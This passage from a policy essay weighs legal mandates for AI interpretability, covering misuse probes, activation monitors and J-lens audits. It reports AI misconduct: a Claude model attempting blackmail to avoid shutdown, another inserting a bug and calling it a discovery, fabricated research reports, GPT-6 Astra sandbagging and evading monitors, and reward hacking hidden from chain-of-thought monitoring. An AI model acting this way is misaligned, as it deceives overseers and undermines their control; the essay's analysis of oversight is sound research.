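Neither method is better in every respect. Kramár and colleagues combined the errors into one figure, giving most weight to false alarms on ordinary requests. The probe's error was 2.6% and the language model's was 2.0%, with wide margins of uncertainty. But the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run, because the monitored model already computes the activations it reads. In the best arrangement, the probe decided the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to the language model. This produced fewer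 errors than either method alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the language model's cost.

The second stage matters because attacks are rare. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, then among a million requests the selected probe would catch about 91 of the 100 short attacks and wrongly flag about 7,000 ordinary requests. Only about 1% of its flags would be correct. A service could not block users based on these flags, but the flagged requests would be few enough for a language model to check.

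The probe did worst on rewritten attacks, the result most relevant to a determined attacker. An alternative design missed only 4% of these attacks but wrongly flagged 44% of ordinary long requests. Google's researchers acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence, but they report that their findings informed Google's deployment of probes in the Gemini service.

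Anthropic has moved in the same direction. The classifiers in its *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) were separate models that read the conversation. They added 23.7% to the computation for each answer and led the service to refuse an additional 0.38% of ordinary conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that linear probes resisted jailbreaks about as well as specially trained classifiers in tests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, when both were set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, a probe that reads every layer needs about 377,000 operations per token, while the model itself needs roughly 54 billion, so the probe adds less than a thousandth of one percent. The jailbreak tests used a fixed collection of jailbreaks, so they do not show how the probes would fare against attackers who kept trying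 new ones.

The LessWrong commenter doubted in 2025 that the techniques were good enough for *mitigating* systemic risks. Within about a year, Google was using its probes to mitigate cyber offence, one of the Code's four specified risks. The probes work because experts can write thousands of examples of harmful requests, and because such requests can be recognised from their text. A language model that reads the text can therefore do the job about as well, so a regulator would have little reason to require a probe.

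### Whether the activations add anything

Interpretability would be harder to replace if activations held evidence that a transcript lacks. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this idea on four open models with 12 to 32 billion parameters. In one task, a person describes a quarrel, asks whether they were in the wrong and hints at the answer they want. The model gives that answer, and the monitor has to tell whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. Sincere and flattering answers look identical because the researchers allowed only one-token answers and switched off written reasoning. They identified the flattering answers by also running each question without the hint. In a second task, the monitor had to tell whether an instruction planted in a software contribution had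 changed a model's decision to accept it.

The researchers built their monitors by giving the model a small set of extra weights that became active only after the conversation ended. These weights could use everything the model had computed during the conversation. The researchers first tested whether such a monitor could detect something absent from the text. They added a random pattern to the model's activations and asked the monitor whether the pattern's sign was positive or negative. The monitor could identify the sign if the pattern was strong enough.

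They then trained more monitors on altered versions of each conversation. One version paraphrased the text, another put the same words into a single message, and a third repeated the conversation after an added instruction. The model processed each version from scratch, so its activations differed from those that had produced the original answer. If the original activations held unique evidence, monitors without them should have done much worse.

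The monitors did only slightly worse with the altered versions than with the original activations. Accuracy here is the chance that a monitor scores a flattering answer higher than a sincere one, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect monitor gets 1. Across the four models, monitors scored between 0.96 and 0.98 with the original activations, between 0.95 and 0.97 with the two versions that kept the original wording, and between 0.87 and 0.91 with paraphrases. The original activations consistently beat the best altered version, but never by more than 0.014.

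This is weaker evidence against white-box testing than it may seem, because the monitors for the altered versions also used the model's internals. Asking the model whether the hint had changed its answer, with no trained monitor, scored between 0.64 and 0.80. A single number from the model's output, measuring how strongly it preferred its answer to the alternative, scored 0.92 to 0.96. An evaluator who could see these output scores but not the activations would have had most of the useful information. Oldfield and colleagues also cite other studies in which activations gave no consistent advantage over the text alone.

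The original activations helped more when a paraphrase changed the model's behaviour. These may be the cases a safety evaluator cares about most, because the evaluator cannot learn what happened by running a similar conversation. But nobody had trained these models to hide anything from a monitor, so the results are weak evidence about a model that conceals a plan.

In the same study, replaying the exact text through the model worked almost as well as using the activations from the live conversation. A developer could therefore keep ordinary transcripts, and an auditor with access to the weights could recreate the activations months later, if the developer had kept that version of the model.

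### White-box evidence before release

Anthropic has published the clearest examples of interpretability in pre-release assessments. The system card (safety report) released with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 describes an experiment in which researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested. The model then misbehaved somewhat more often in some scenarios. Orgad and colleagues count Anthropic's analysis of activations in a 2025 safety audit among the fairly few studies with a precise and tested practical use.

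Gurnee and colleagues later repeated this kind of experiment on Sonnet 4.5 with the J-lens. In their scenario, the model manages a company's email and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. Before the model had written anything, the lens showed "leverage", "threat" and "survival". It also showed "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model had recognised that the scenario was invented. The researchers then removed the patterns for about two dozen such words from the model's middle layers and ran each of six versions of the scenario 30 times.

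In normal runs, the model never attempted blackmail, and in 71% of them it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test. With the patterns removed, it mentioned a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180, or about 7%. An evaluator who saw no attempts in 180 independent runs could have concluded with 95% confidence that the true rate was below about 1.7%. This would have been correct for the scenario as the model saw it, but misleading about what the model might do if it believed the scenario was real.

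The experiment is evidence only that the model behaved well in this test partly because it recognised that it was being tested. In most of the altered runs the model still refused, usually on ethical grounds. The 7% is not an estimate of how often the model would attempt blackmail in real use, because users do not remove patterns from its activations. Nanda suspected a simpler explanation for part of the effect. Removing the patterns makes the model less likely to write words like "test", and a model that has not written that it is being tested may then act differently. He still expected some real effect, because the unaltered model had not attempted blackmail even in runs where it never mentioned a test. Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by blocking those words in the output without changing the activations.

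In other cases the lens helped to explain behaviour that was already visible. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.5, the tester gave the model invented search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored them and reported made-up research progress instead. The lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" at the search results, so the model apparently took them for an attempt to manipulate it. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model failed to find a software flaw and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "fake" before the model wrote anything about deception. An evaluator who read the whole transcript would have caught the misconduct anyway, but the lens output gave some evidence that it was not an honest mistake.

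**Measuring awareness of tests.** Gurnee and colleagues also tried to use the J-lens to score how strongly a model represents its situation as artificial. They checked the score against natural-language autoencoders, which translate activations into sentences. Across about 94,000 points in audits of Opus 4.6, the autoencoders flagged 198 where the model seemed to recognise a test without saying so. The J-lens score ranked a flagged point above an unflagged one 85% of the time.

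That figure is less impressive than it sounds because the flagged points are very rare. A threshold that caught three quarters of them, about 150, might also pick out a fifth of all the others, nearly 19,000. The comparison also cannot reveal errors that both tools share. When researchers rewrote test prompts to look more like real use, the score fell in all eleven sets of prompts, as expected. But only ten of sixteen evaluations scored higher on average than ordinary conversations with Claude. The model may not have recognised the other six as tests, or it may have recognised them without the score reflecting it.

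**Automated auditors.** Developers produce far more transcripts than people can read, so Anthropic also gave the J-lens to a model acting as an investigator. This investigator judged 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 had represented internally in six transcripts. On four transcripts, it did about as well as an investigator using natural-language autoencoders. It did much worse on one in which a scoring rule rewarded even numbers and Opus 4.6, asked for an odd number, answered 42. It averaged 4.5 points out of 10 on that transcript, while the investigator using autoencoders averaged 10. The researchers had taken the correct answers from earlier work with the autoencoders, which gave that tool an advantage and means that the scores measure agreement with the earlier work more than accuracy.

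An assessor who gets a suspicious reading from the J-lens has good reason to investigate further. If the lens suggested that a model had recognised a test, Nanda would think this "a moderate amount" more likely. He expected many false positives and thought the method better at producing hypotheses than confirming them. The evidence becomes considerably stronger if the assessor then changes the relevant activations and the model's behaviour changes as predicted.

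The absence of suspicious words proves much less. The lens can show only concepts that correspond to single tokens, so it shows "prompt" and "injection" separately and may not show a more unusual idea at all. It lists concepts without showing how they relate, so "blackmail" could reflect a plan, a fear or a refusal. The researchers cannot make sense of some readings. The model can also perform well-practised tasks without using the representations the lens reads, and a harmful habit might become automatic in the same way. Gurnee and colleagues therefore decline to claim that monitoring with the lens would be sufficient, or that it would reveal every sophisticated plan.

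Other researchers can at least check the J-lens, and other companies could try it without a large research programme. Nanda's team reproduced its central results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, but could not reproduce the experiments on poetry and arithmetic, perhaps because of errors or because the model was weaker. The team also built a lens for a much larger model, with 397 billion parameters, in about an hour on eight specialised chips.

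Gurnee and colleagues describe no case in which Anthropic delayed or cancelled a release because of an interpretability finding. Anthropic included the Sonnet 4.5 findings in the model's system card and released the model. In these examples so far, interpretability has helped developers understand and report on a model, but they could have decided to release it based on behavioural tests alone. At Google, the published probes screen requests after release. Nanda wrote in 2026 that he still wanted to reproduce the J-lens for audits of Gemini, and he predicted that it would be moderately useful.

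### Expert verdicts and the 2027 goal

Interpretability researchers are often among the field's stricter critics. In May 2025 Nanda argued that interpretability would not reliably find deceptive AI, although he considered it worth having as one safeguard among several. In his commentary on the J-lens a year later, he was more enthusiastic about the research but kept that judgement. He did not expect the lens to flag everything important, and added that "basically no existing interpretability technique meets this bar".

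Orgad and colleagues find that the field has had little practical influence relative to its size. Many studies use small models and simple tasks, such as predicting one next token, and they often omit comparisons with simpler methods. Lan and colleagues believe that safety-critical industries make little use of the field's findings because nobody can certify that the findings are valid. They cite a warning from leading researchers that studies leave significant room for subjective interpretation unless hypotheses are tested extensively. These criticisms apply more strongly to explanations of how a model works than to a misuse probe, because developers can count a probe's errors without explaining what it detects.

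Anthropic has a more ambitious target. In April 2025 Amodei wrote that the company aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He presented this as a goal, not a forecast, and the company has made visible progress towards it. Within fifteen months, its researchers had produced a method that needs few resources. It detected signs of two planted faults and helped to reveal a weakness in one of the company's own tests.

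It is hard to say how close that brings the company to the goal, because nobody has a list of model problems from which to calculate "most". If model problems include harmful requests from users, probes already detect many of them. If the term means dangerous aims that a model conceals, the evidence is limited to a few planted faults and some suggestive readings from real models. Showing that the methods work "reliably" would require error rates on cases that the researchers did not already understand, and the J-lens paper does not provide them. On this evidence, Anthropic is unlikely to be able to show by the start of 2027 that it has met the goal for concealed aims, even if its methods are better than anyone can yet prove.

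Interpretability is therefore immature for showing that a model has no hidden aims and for explaining in detail how large models reach their answers. That description is doubtful for misuse probes, which have measured error rates and are used in a commercial service. Pre-release work with tools like the J-lens is in between, because it can produce evidence that behavioural tests missed, but assessors cannot yet give an error rate for that evidence. The table rates four uses against the criteria for a compulsory test.

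| Criterion | Misuse probes | Audits for planted objectives | J-lens readings before release | Clearing a model of hidden aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A procedure others can follow | Largely met; designs are public but much of the data is private | Partly met; teams choose their own methods | Largely met; outsiders reproduced the central results | Not met |
| Agreement between assessors | Likely with a fixed probe and threshold | Three of four teams found the objective, with unequal access | Not measured; assessors choose which words matter | Not measured |
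| Known error rates | Met for several kinds of request | Not met; too few cases | Not met | Not met |
| Transfer to natural faults | Partly met; many test attacks are synthetic | Doubtful | Suggestive cases in released models | Unknown |
| Reliability under pressure | Weak against rewritten attacks | Not established | Not established | Unknown |
| Feasible cost | Met | Probably met where specialists are available | Met | Unknown |
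| An effect on release | Limited; probes block requests after release | None; the model was built for research | None in the cases described | None so far |

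## Arguments for requiring interpretability, and the replies

Several recent American proposals would make safety testing compulsory without singling out interpretability. A 2025 Senate bill, described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, would require developers to submit their most powerful models to the government for testing before release. A coalition of conservative groups has asked President Trump to order safety tests before release, according to The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*. Anyone who wants the law to require interpretability as well has to explain why ordinary tests are not enough, or why companies would not do interpretability work anyway. Four arguments address these points, and they support rather different duties.

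### When good behaviour proves too little

The most direct argument concerns loss of control, where a regulator cannot wait for the harm to find out whether a model was safe.

1. A rule about results works only if the regulator can tell whether a company has achieved the result.
2. For loss of control, the regulator has to infer this from tests before release.
3. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use.
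4. Evidence from inside the model can reveal whether that has happened.
5. Therefore the rule should require evidence from inside the model.

Regulators can rely on crash tests because engineers have a theory that connects the test to the road. Force equals mass times acceleration, so a car that protects its passengers at 50 km/h should also protect them at lower speeds. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody has such a theory for language models. In its example, a regulator tests a talking toy with six requests, three of them dangerous. All three dangerous requests contain the word "help", so a toy that refused any request containing "help" would pass, but it might still tell a child how to build a bomb if the child left that word out.

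Doctors prescribed lithium for decades without knowing how it worked, because trials had shown its effects on similar patients. Testing a model on a large random sample of real requests could likewise support predictions about how it will handle similar requests, so Stanovsky and colleagues go too far when they conclude that no benchmark of any size can indicate how a model will behave. But this reasoning fails if the model behaves differently because it is being tested. Researchers reduce a related problem in drug trials by not telling patients whether they are getting the drug, although it is harder to keep a capable model from detecting that it is being tested.

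There is good evidence that this happens. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported on training meant to stop models from acting covertly. After the training, the models acted covertly much less often, but they also remarked more often in their reasoning that they were being tested. Further experiments suggested that this awareness reduced the covert actions, so some of the improvement might not carry over to ordinary use.

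The researchers could study this because the models wrote down their suspicions, but chains of thought may be becoming less reliable as evidence. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When researchers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them during sabotage tasks.

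These results come largely from tests in which researchers told the model to hide, so they show that Astra can evade monitors, but not that it tends to. OpenAI found no sign of secret messages in the chain of thought, and found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions overall. A regulator who relies on the chain of thought still has to worry about Astra's ability to evade monitors. OpenAI itself concluded that developers need ways of auditing models beyond reading the chain of thought.

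Future designs could leave monitors with less reasoning to read. Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes text through the same layers several times and can do more work before it writes anything. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for keeping chains of thought readable. Such a standard would protect an existing behavioural test, so someone could share these worries without wanting an interpretability mandate.

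These arguments show that regulators need better evidence, but not that interpretability can supply it. Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, compares looking for deceit in a model's outward behaviour to asking people whether they are terrorists. The comparison is fair, but the weakness of behavioural tests doesn't make interpretability tools reliable. These tools have detected models recognising that they were being tested, as with Sonnet 4.5, but nobody knows how many cases they miss.

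Hendrycks and Hiscott, in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), doubt that explaining a model neuron by neuron or circuit by circuit will ever provide the evidence. The weights of a large model fill terabytes, but a useful explanation has to be short enough for a person to grasp, so it would leave out rare cases, where safety problems often arise. They also cite past disappointments. Saliency maps are supposed to highlight the parts of an image that a model relied on, but they barely changed when researchers set some of the model's layers to random values. Google DeepMind spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that handled one task, and those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

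But Hendrycks and Hiscott still recommend looking inside models, by reading and altering patterns of activity across many neurons at once. This also requires access to the activations. Their criticisms therefore count strongly against requiring developers to map circuits, but only weakly against requiring them to examine a model's internals by whatever means work.

More realistic behavioural tests are a stronger alternative to interpretability. OpenAI compared Astra with Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from its own internal use of Codex, its programming tool, and Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. Like the road tests that exposed Volkswagen, this simulation is closer to normal use. But it has limits even if a model detects nothing unusual. If monitors found no serious misconduct in 54,000 independent tasks, the true rate could still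 be as high as about one in 18,000. At ten million tasks a day, that would be more than 500 incidents. The estimate also assumes that the monitors detect any misconduct, and no simulation of today's work covers situations that have not yet arisen.

Stanovsky and colleagues advise regulators to ignore a model's internals and require a human to approve its decisions in the most dangerous uses, rather than wait for better tests of either kind. Human approval might work for a medical diagnosis, but it would be hard to apply to agents that take thousands of steps an hour.

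The argument best supports a duty to show that test results carry over to ordinary use. Developers could meet this duty with interpretability, realistic simulations or both. If models learn to distinguish even the most realistic simulations from ordinary use, interpretability may be the only way to comply, in which case the duty would in effect require it.

### Forcing the technology to develop

Supporters of a mandate can also accept that the tools are weak and treat this as a reason to legislate:

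1. Companies solve technical problems faster if they cannot sell their products until they do.
2. Interpretability is not reliable enough yet, but it could become so.
3. Therefore lawmakers should require it from a future date.

American limits on car emissions are an encouraging precedent because they led manufacturers to adopt new technology. In 1970 Congress required new cars to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons by the 1975 model year, and 90% less nitrogen oxides by 1976. Manufacturers protested that they did not have the technology. In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency gave them an extra year and set weaker interim limits, but these were still strict enough that most 1975 cars had catalytic converters, which turn the pollutants into less harmful gases. Congress later postponed or relaxed the full limits, and the national standard for nitrogen oxides did not reach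 the original target until the 1990s.

However, Congress limited exhaust emissions and did not require manufacturers to fit catalytic converters. Honda met the 1975 limits with a new engine that did not need one. A law requiring converters would have made Honda add an unnecessary part. The precedent therefore supports strict targets for results, not a law that names a technique.

The manufacturers also had two advantages that AI developers lack. They could measure emissions precisely, and catalytic converters had existed since the 1950s, although leaded petrol ruined them. Once regulators made sure unleaded petrol was available, the remaining problems were mostly engineering. No one knows of an interpretability method that would reliably find concealed aims once some outside obstacle was removed.

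A closer equivalent would be a detection target. From 2032, for example, developers might have to show that their auditors can find 90% of the faults a regulator has planted in copies of their models. The auditors could use interpretability, red-teaming or anything else. This would push developers to improve their tests without favouring one method, although finding planted faults would still be imperfect evidence that the auditors can find natural ones.

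The main difficulty is what to do if nobody meets the target. In 1973 officials could allow another year because they understood the harm another year of dirty air would do. If no AI developer met the detection target, officials would have to ban all new frontier models or waive the rule for the systems that prompted it. In April 2025 Amodei was willing to bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems within five to ten years. That gives some support to a date in the early 2030s, but a prediction, even a confident one, is a poor basis for a ban.

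In Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"*, Dean Ball argues that neural networks may never be perfectly explainable, because training searches for whatever works, whether or not people can understand it. He still expects them to become fairly predictable. If he is right, developers could never comply with a law that required complete explanations, but they might be able to comply with one that required a certain detection rate.

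The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026 according to Digital Policy Alert, would put pressure on assessors. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed verifier. Applicants for a licence would propose their own tests and explain how they would keep them up to date. Officials would revoke the licence if new technology made the verifier's methods obsolete. They would also revoke it if models the verifier had approved proved not safe enough, unless the verifier had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

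The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, written about an earlier draft, defends private verifiers on the ground that "the tests don't exist yet". Such a law is technology-forcing but leaves the choice of technology open, as the car-emission limits did. It still relies on officials to judge whether proposed tests are adequate. If they misjudge, nobody might realise that a verifier should lose its licence until a disaster happens.

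### Whether companies spend too little

The argument from competition is about money, and it would apply even if everyone agreed on the best techniques:

1. Better interpretability would benefit the public, but a company that pays for it receives only part of the benefit.
2. Competitors can spend the same money on making their models more capable.
3. Therefore companies will spend too little on interpretability unless the law requires it.

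Suppose a research programme would cost a developer $50 million and prevent $500 million of expected harm. If the developer would bear only 5% of that harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, the programme would save it only $25 million. The developer would have no financial reason to fund it, even though the total benefit would be ten times the cost.

Governments could solve this problem by subsidising interpretability. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* recommends grants, prizes, tax credits and commitments to buy interpretability tools once they exist. It also recommends research agreements between AI companies, interpretability organisations and federal agencies, and a preference for more interpretable systems when the government buys AI. In the example, a $30 million grant would reduce the developer's cost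 to $20 million. This is less than the $25 million the developer would save, so it would go ahead without a mandate.

Interpretability may also be more profitable than the argument assumes. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to gain a unique commercial advantage from it, especially in industries that value explanations of decisions, and he told competitors who disliked this to invest more themselves. A bank will pay to know why a model rejected a mortgage application, but few customers will pay to have a model searched for concealed aims. Companies are therefore likely to neglect the research that matters most for preventing loss of control.

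The better reply to the case for grants is that they pay for methods but do not make anyone use them. A university can develop an excellent test for deception with public money, but only the developer can run it on an unreleased model or give someone else the access needed. The preference in government purchasing would give only developers that want government contracts a reason to use the test. It would also require officials to rank companies' interpretability efforts, which the Federation of American Scientists admits is currently difficult. The Federation suggests working on standard measures, but concedes that even this may be premature. A mandate would face the same difficulty, since officials who cannot rank companies' efforts will struggle to say which are good enough.

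The argument also applies to other kinds of safety research, which companies have the same reason to neglect. It therefore supports a general spending requirement, like the 10% of research hours suggested in the Code's second draft, at least as well as an interpretability requirement. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue in AI Frontiers that one branch of interpretability has already received too much money for its results. A general requirement would let a company that agreed with them fund other safety research instead.

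### What outside assessors need

The last argument does not rely on developers to examine their own models:

1. Assessors who can only question a model will miss faults that they could find with access to its internals.
2. Developers have reasons to refuse that access.
3. Therefore the law should require white-box assessment.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that assessors need to see more of a model than its answers. A model can receive so many possible inputs that assessors who see only its answers have to guess which inputs matter. A developer that knows the test questions can fix the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Assessors also cannot tell whether the model itself refuses a dangerous request or a separate filter blocks it, so they do not know what would happen if the filter failed. When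 Casper and colleagues wrote, every publicly known outside audit of a leading proprietary model had relied on this limited access. They suspected that developers restricted access because they feared leaks, and also embarrassment and legal liability if assessors found problems.

More access allows other kinds of test, as their comparison shows.

| What assessors can use | What this adds |
|---|---|
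| The model's answers | Standard questions and handwritten attacks |
| The probabilities behind the answers | Attacks that use the probabilities as a guide |
| The weights and activations, through the developer's own computers | Calculated attacks, further training and interpretability |
| Training data, documents and internal test results | Tracing a fault to its cause and testing what the developer did not |

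Much of the benefit of white-box access comes from tests that don't explain how a model works, so even an assessor with no faith in interpretability would want the weights. Assessors can use gradients to find an input that breaks a safeguard, or train the model a little further to see whether dangerous knowledge resurfaces. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which a small number of harmful examples removed nearly all of a model's safety training.

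Casper and colleagues argue for interpretability with the example of a model that might flatter users by adapting its answers to their politics. Talking to the model can reveal examples of this, but failing to find any proves little. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether a user had claimed to be liberal or conservative, that would be stronger evidence against flattery of this kind, because a model that does not represent the difference cannot adapt to it. But assessors could show only that the classifiers they tried had failed, and a more powerful one might succeed. In practice, few models would pass the test, since a capable model almost certainly represents such an obvious fact about a user, whether or not it adapts its answers to it.

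*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a more cautious view of access, treating the ability to question a model as the minimum for an informative audit. It says this limited access works for any kind of model, avoids some risks of fuller access, and gives results guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice. The last claim is true of a model that treats an assessor like any other user, but doubtful for one that recognises an audit. The paper leaves open when assessors need more, and a model that can recognise tests is a good candidate for fuller access.

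The argument therefore supports a duty to give access. The FRONTIER Act, which comes close to this, would require a developer to give its verifier timely access to the systems, records, staff and other information reasonably necessary for the assessment. The developer could impose reasonable security rules, but the verifier would have to describe any important limits on access in its report. The verifier would choose which techniques to use. The Code's access provisions work similarly. Such a duty can apply while interpretability is immature, because assessors can use the access for other tests and add better methods as they appear.

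Casper and colleagues acknowledge that access alone is not enough either, because assessors may lack the skill to use it or may hesitate to criticise a developer they depend on for future work. They add that publishing which access and methods the assessors used would at least let others judge how much weight to give a favourable report.

### Training a model to pass

Some objections would remain even if interpretability became much more reliable. One is that developers would train their models to pass the required test, which would make the test useless.

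In March 2025 OpenAI researchers described a model that cheated on programming tasks and often wrote about its plans to do so in its chain of thought. When they penalised these thoughts during training, the model learned to cheat without mentioning it. Training on a deception probe's score could make the probe unreliable in the same way. This would be worse than making an ordinary test unreliable, because regulators would want the probe as a check on tests that the model can recognise as tests.

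Repeated retraining can also spoil a test even when no one is trying to evade the rule. According to Stanovsky and colleagues, this can happen even when the changes come from separate projects. For example, developers might copy whichever version passed.

Lawmakers could forbid developers to train models on the required test, although inspectors would find it hard to prove a violation. Requiring developers to report a score without setting a pass mark would help more. A developer that may release a model with a poor score if it explains why has less reason to manipulate the score, though it still has some, since a poor score could alarm customers and investors. Developers can also game behavioural tests, so the danger of gaming is no reason to exclude interpretability in particular.

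### Explanation duties in credit law

Lenders in the United States have had to explain refusals since the 1970s, which shows how a company can comply with such a duty without understanding much about its decisions. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must give its principal reasons, not just state that the applicant's score was too low. But the official commentary lets the lender leave out how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and it does not prescribe a method for choosing the reasons. The lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for either people who barely passed or all applicants, or it may use another method that gives substantially similar results.

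These methods can disagree. Suppose an applicant scores 12 points below the first average for existing debts and 10 points below it for length of credit history, but 16 points below the second average for debts and 20 points below it for length of credit history. The main reason is debt by the first method and length of credit history by the second. The lender could defend either answer, even though it uses a simple points system that it fully understands.

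Neural networks make the problem worse. Casper and colleagues cite research showing that explanations built from a system's inputs and outputs often fail to identify what caused a decision. Someone could also manipulate these methods to produce respectable reasons for a harmful decision. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, told lenders that an algorithm's complexity did not excuse them from giving specific reasons. Such guidance is easy to withdraw, and in May 2025 the Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents at once. The duty to give specific reasons is more secure because it is in the Act and Regulation B.

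Explanation duties can still influence what companies build. Amodei describes the legal requirement to explain mortgage decisions as a barrier to using opaque AI models for them. If lenders choose simpler models for this reason, the law has had an effect, even though the reasons they send to applicants are sometimes arbitrary. A mandate for frontier models would probably not have that benefit, because no developer has a simpler model with the same abilities. It would be more likely to produce long reports that give plausible names to a model's components.

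Regulators could make such reports harder to fake by asking companies to test their explanations, as researchers do when they switch off part of a model. If a lender says it refused an applicant because of debt, its system should accept an otherwise identical applicant with sufficiently lower debts. These tests would expose many bad explanations, but passing one would not show that an explanation was complete.

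### When a passed test increases the danger

An accurate test can also do harm if people trust it too much. In the earlier invented example, 2% of models had a hidden harmful objective, and the weaker test reduced this to about 1.1% among the models it cleared. If developers then relaxed their other precautions for cleared models, and this made a bad model twice as likely to cause a disaster, the public would be worse off than with no test. With the better test, which reduced the share to about 0.1%, a bad model would have to become nearly twenty times as dangerous before the test did more harm than good.

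Casper and colleagues argue for deeper access because they think audits based only on a model's answers are poor and can create unjustified trust. The danger of false assurance therefore does not favour behavioural tests over interpretability. The practical reply is to forbid developers from dropping other precautions because of a clean result, at least until researchers have measured how often the test misses a bad model. This would be difficult to enforce because developers rarely have to explain why they spend less on monitoring.

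### Who would gain from a mandate

A mandate would suit companies that already have large interpretability teams. Anthropic is the obvious example, since its chief executive has described interpretability as a commercial advantage. Its competitors might reasonably distrust any proposal to make interpretability a legal duty.

Anthropic's public position does not fit this suspicion very well. In the same essay, Amodei opposed making companies run interpretability tests at that stage, because it was unclear what a law should require. He preferred a duty to disclose, though this would also have drawn attention to Anthropic's strengths. The company has since asked for stricter rules in general. Quartz (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic said it was time to move beyond transparency to "more serious and binding regulation of AI". A company can benefit from a good rule, so its motives do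 not settle whether the rule is justified, but they are a reason to check its claims about cost and feasibility with someone else.

The likely effect on competition depends on which companies the rule covers. The FRONTIER Act's requirement to hire a verifier would apply only to developers that spend billions of dollars, for which a few more specialists are a minor expense. The AI Act's computing threshold might eventually cover hundreds of models, some from companies with no interpretability staff. Such companies could hire outside specialists or use published methods, as Google DeepMind's team did when it reproduced Anthropic's J-lens, but they would depend on larger competitors to keep publishing.

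A rule that named a technique would also favor the company that invented it. Drafters can avoid much of this by specifying what a test must detect. They should also involve people who have no stake in a particular method, which may be hard because AI companies employ so many of the experts.

### Access and the risk of theft

Each additional person with access to a model's weights might leak them or be hacked. Leaks are also becoming more serious. OpenAI says that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them. Anyone who stole its weights could try to train away the refusals that limit what ordinary users can do with it.

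Casper and colleagues think developers can keep the additional risk small. Assessors could run their analyses on the developer's computers without copying the weights. They could develop their tests on a mock version of the model, then submit them to be run on the real one. Where this is too restrictive, assessors could work in a secure room at the company. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries into nuclear facilities. Financial auditors also handle valuable secrets, under confidentiality agreements and rules against conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit one another's researchers.

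The technical safeguards are hard to design because activations can reveal weights. A layer typically multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights and adds up the results. An assessor who can see these inputs and the exact sums can calculate every weight in a layer with *n* inputs from *n* independent examples. Each token supplies one example, so a long magazine article might be enough for a layer with 10,000 inputs. A developer can prevent this by returning only summaries, such as a probe's score, or by limiting how many activations leave its computers. But either restriction rules out some legitimate analyses, and Casper and colleagues describe designing a secure, flexible and comprehensive system as an open problem.

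If the developer runs the assessor's programs, the assessor must also trust the developer to run them on the right model and return the true results. The assessor could check this by including some questions whose answers it already knows, or by watching the work on site.

These risks come from giving access to outsiders. A rule that only required developers to examine their own models would hardly add to the risks, because some of the developers' employees can already use the weights. But it would leave the public dependent on developers' accounts of what they found.

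## A duty to disclose interpretability testing before release

A disclosure duty would give developers less choice about what they report. They would have to state before release which interpretability tests they had run and what they had found, but they would not have to run any. Dario Amodei is the best-known advocate of this duty, and his company's views on what the law should require have changed considerably since 2023.

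### Anthropic's position from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's *AI Accountability Policy Comment*, sent to a US government agency in 2023, urged governments to fund interpretability research "without yet mandating" fully interpretable systems. Developers could not have complied with such a mandate, and officials could not have checked compliance because nobody knew how to measure interpretability. Anthropic also warned governments about "explanations" that give no real insight into a model. But it thought explainability requirements might later become reasonable for models above some level of capability, and might lead laboratories to invest more in the research.

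The company already favoured requiring developers to disclose their evaluation methods and results, but not publicly if that would expose intellectual property. It treated interpretability as a separate, longer-term subject, so it did not propose that developers disclose interpretability tests.

In April 2025, Amodei argued that it was too early to require interpretability, but he wanted companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Companies could then learn from one another, and outsiders could see which of them behaved more responsibly. He also expected such tests to become a key part of how Anthropic decides whether to release its most capable models, so his proposal would cover testing that his own company hoped to do routinely.

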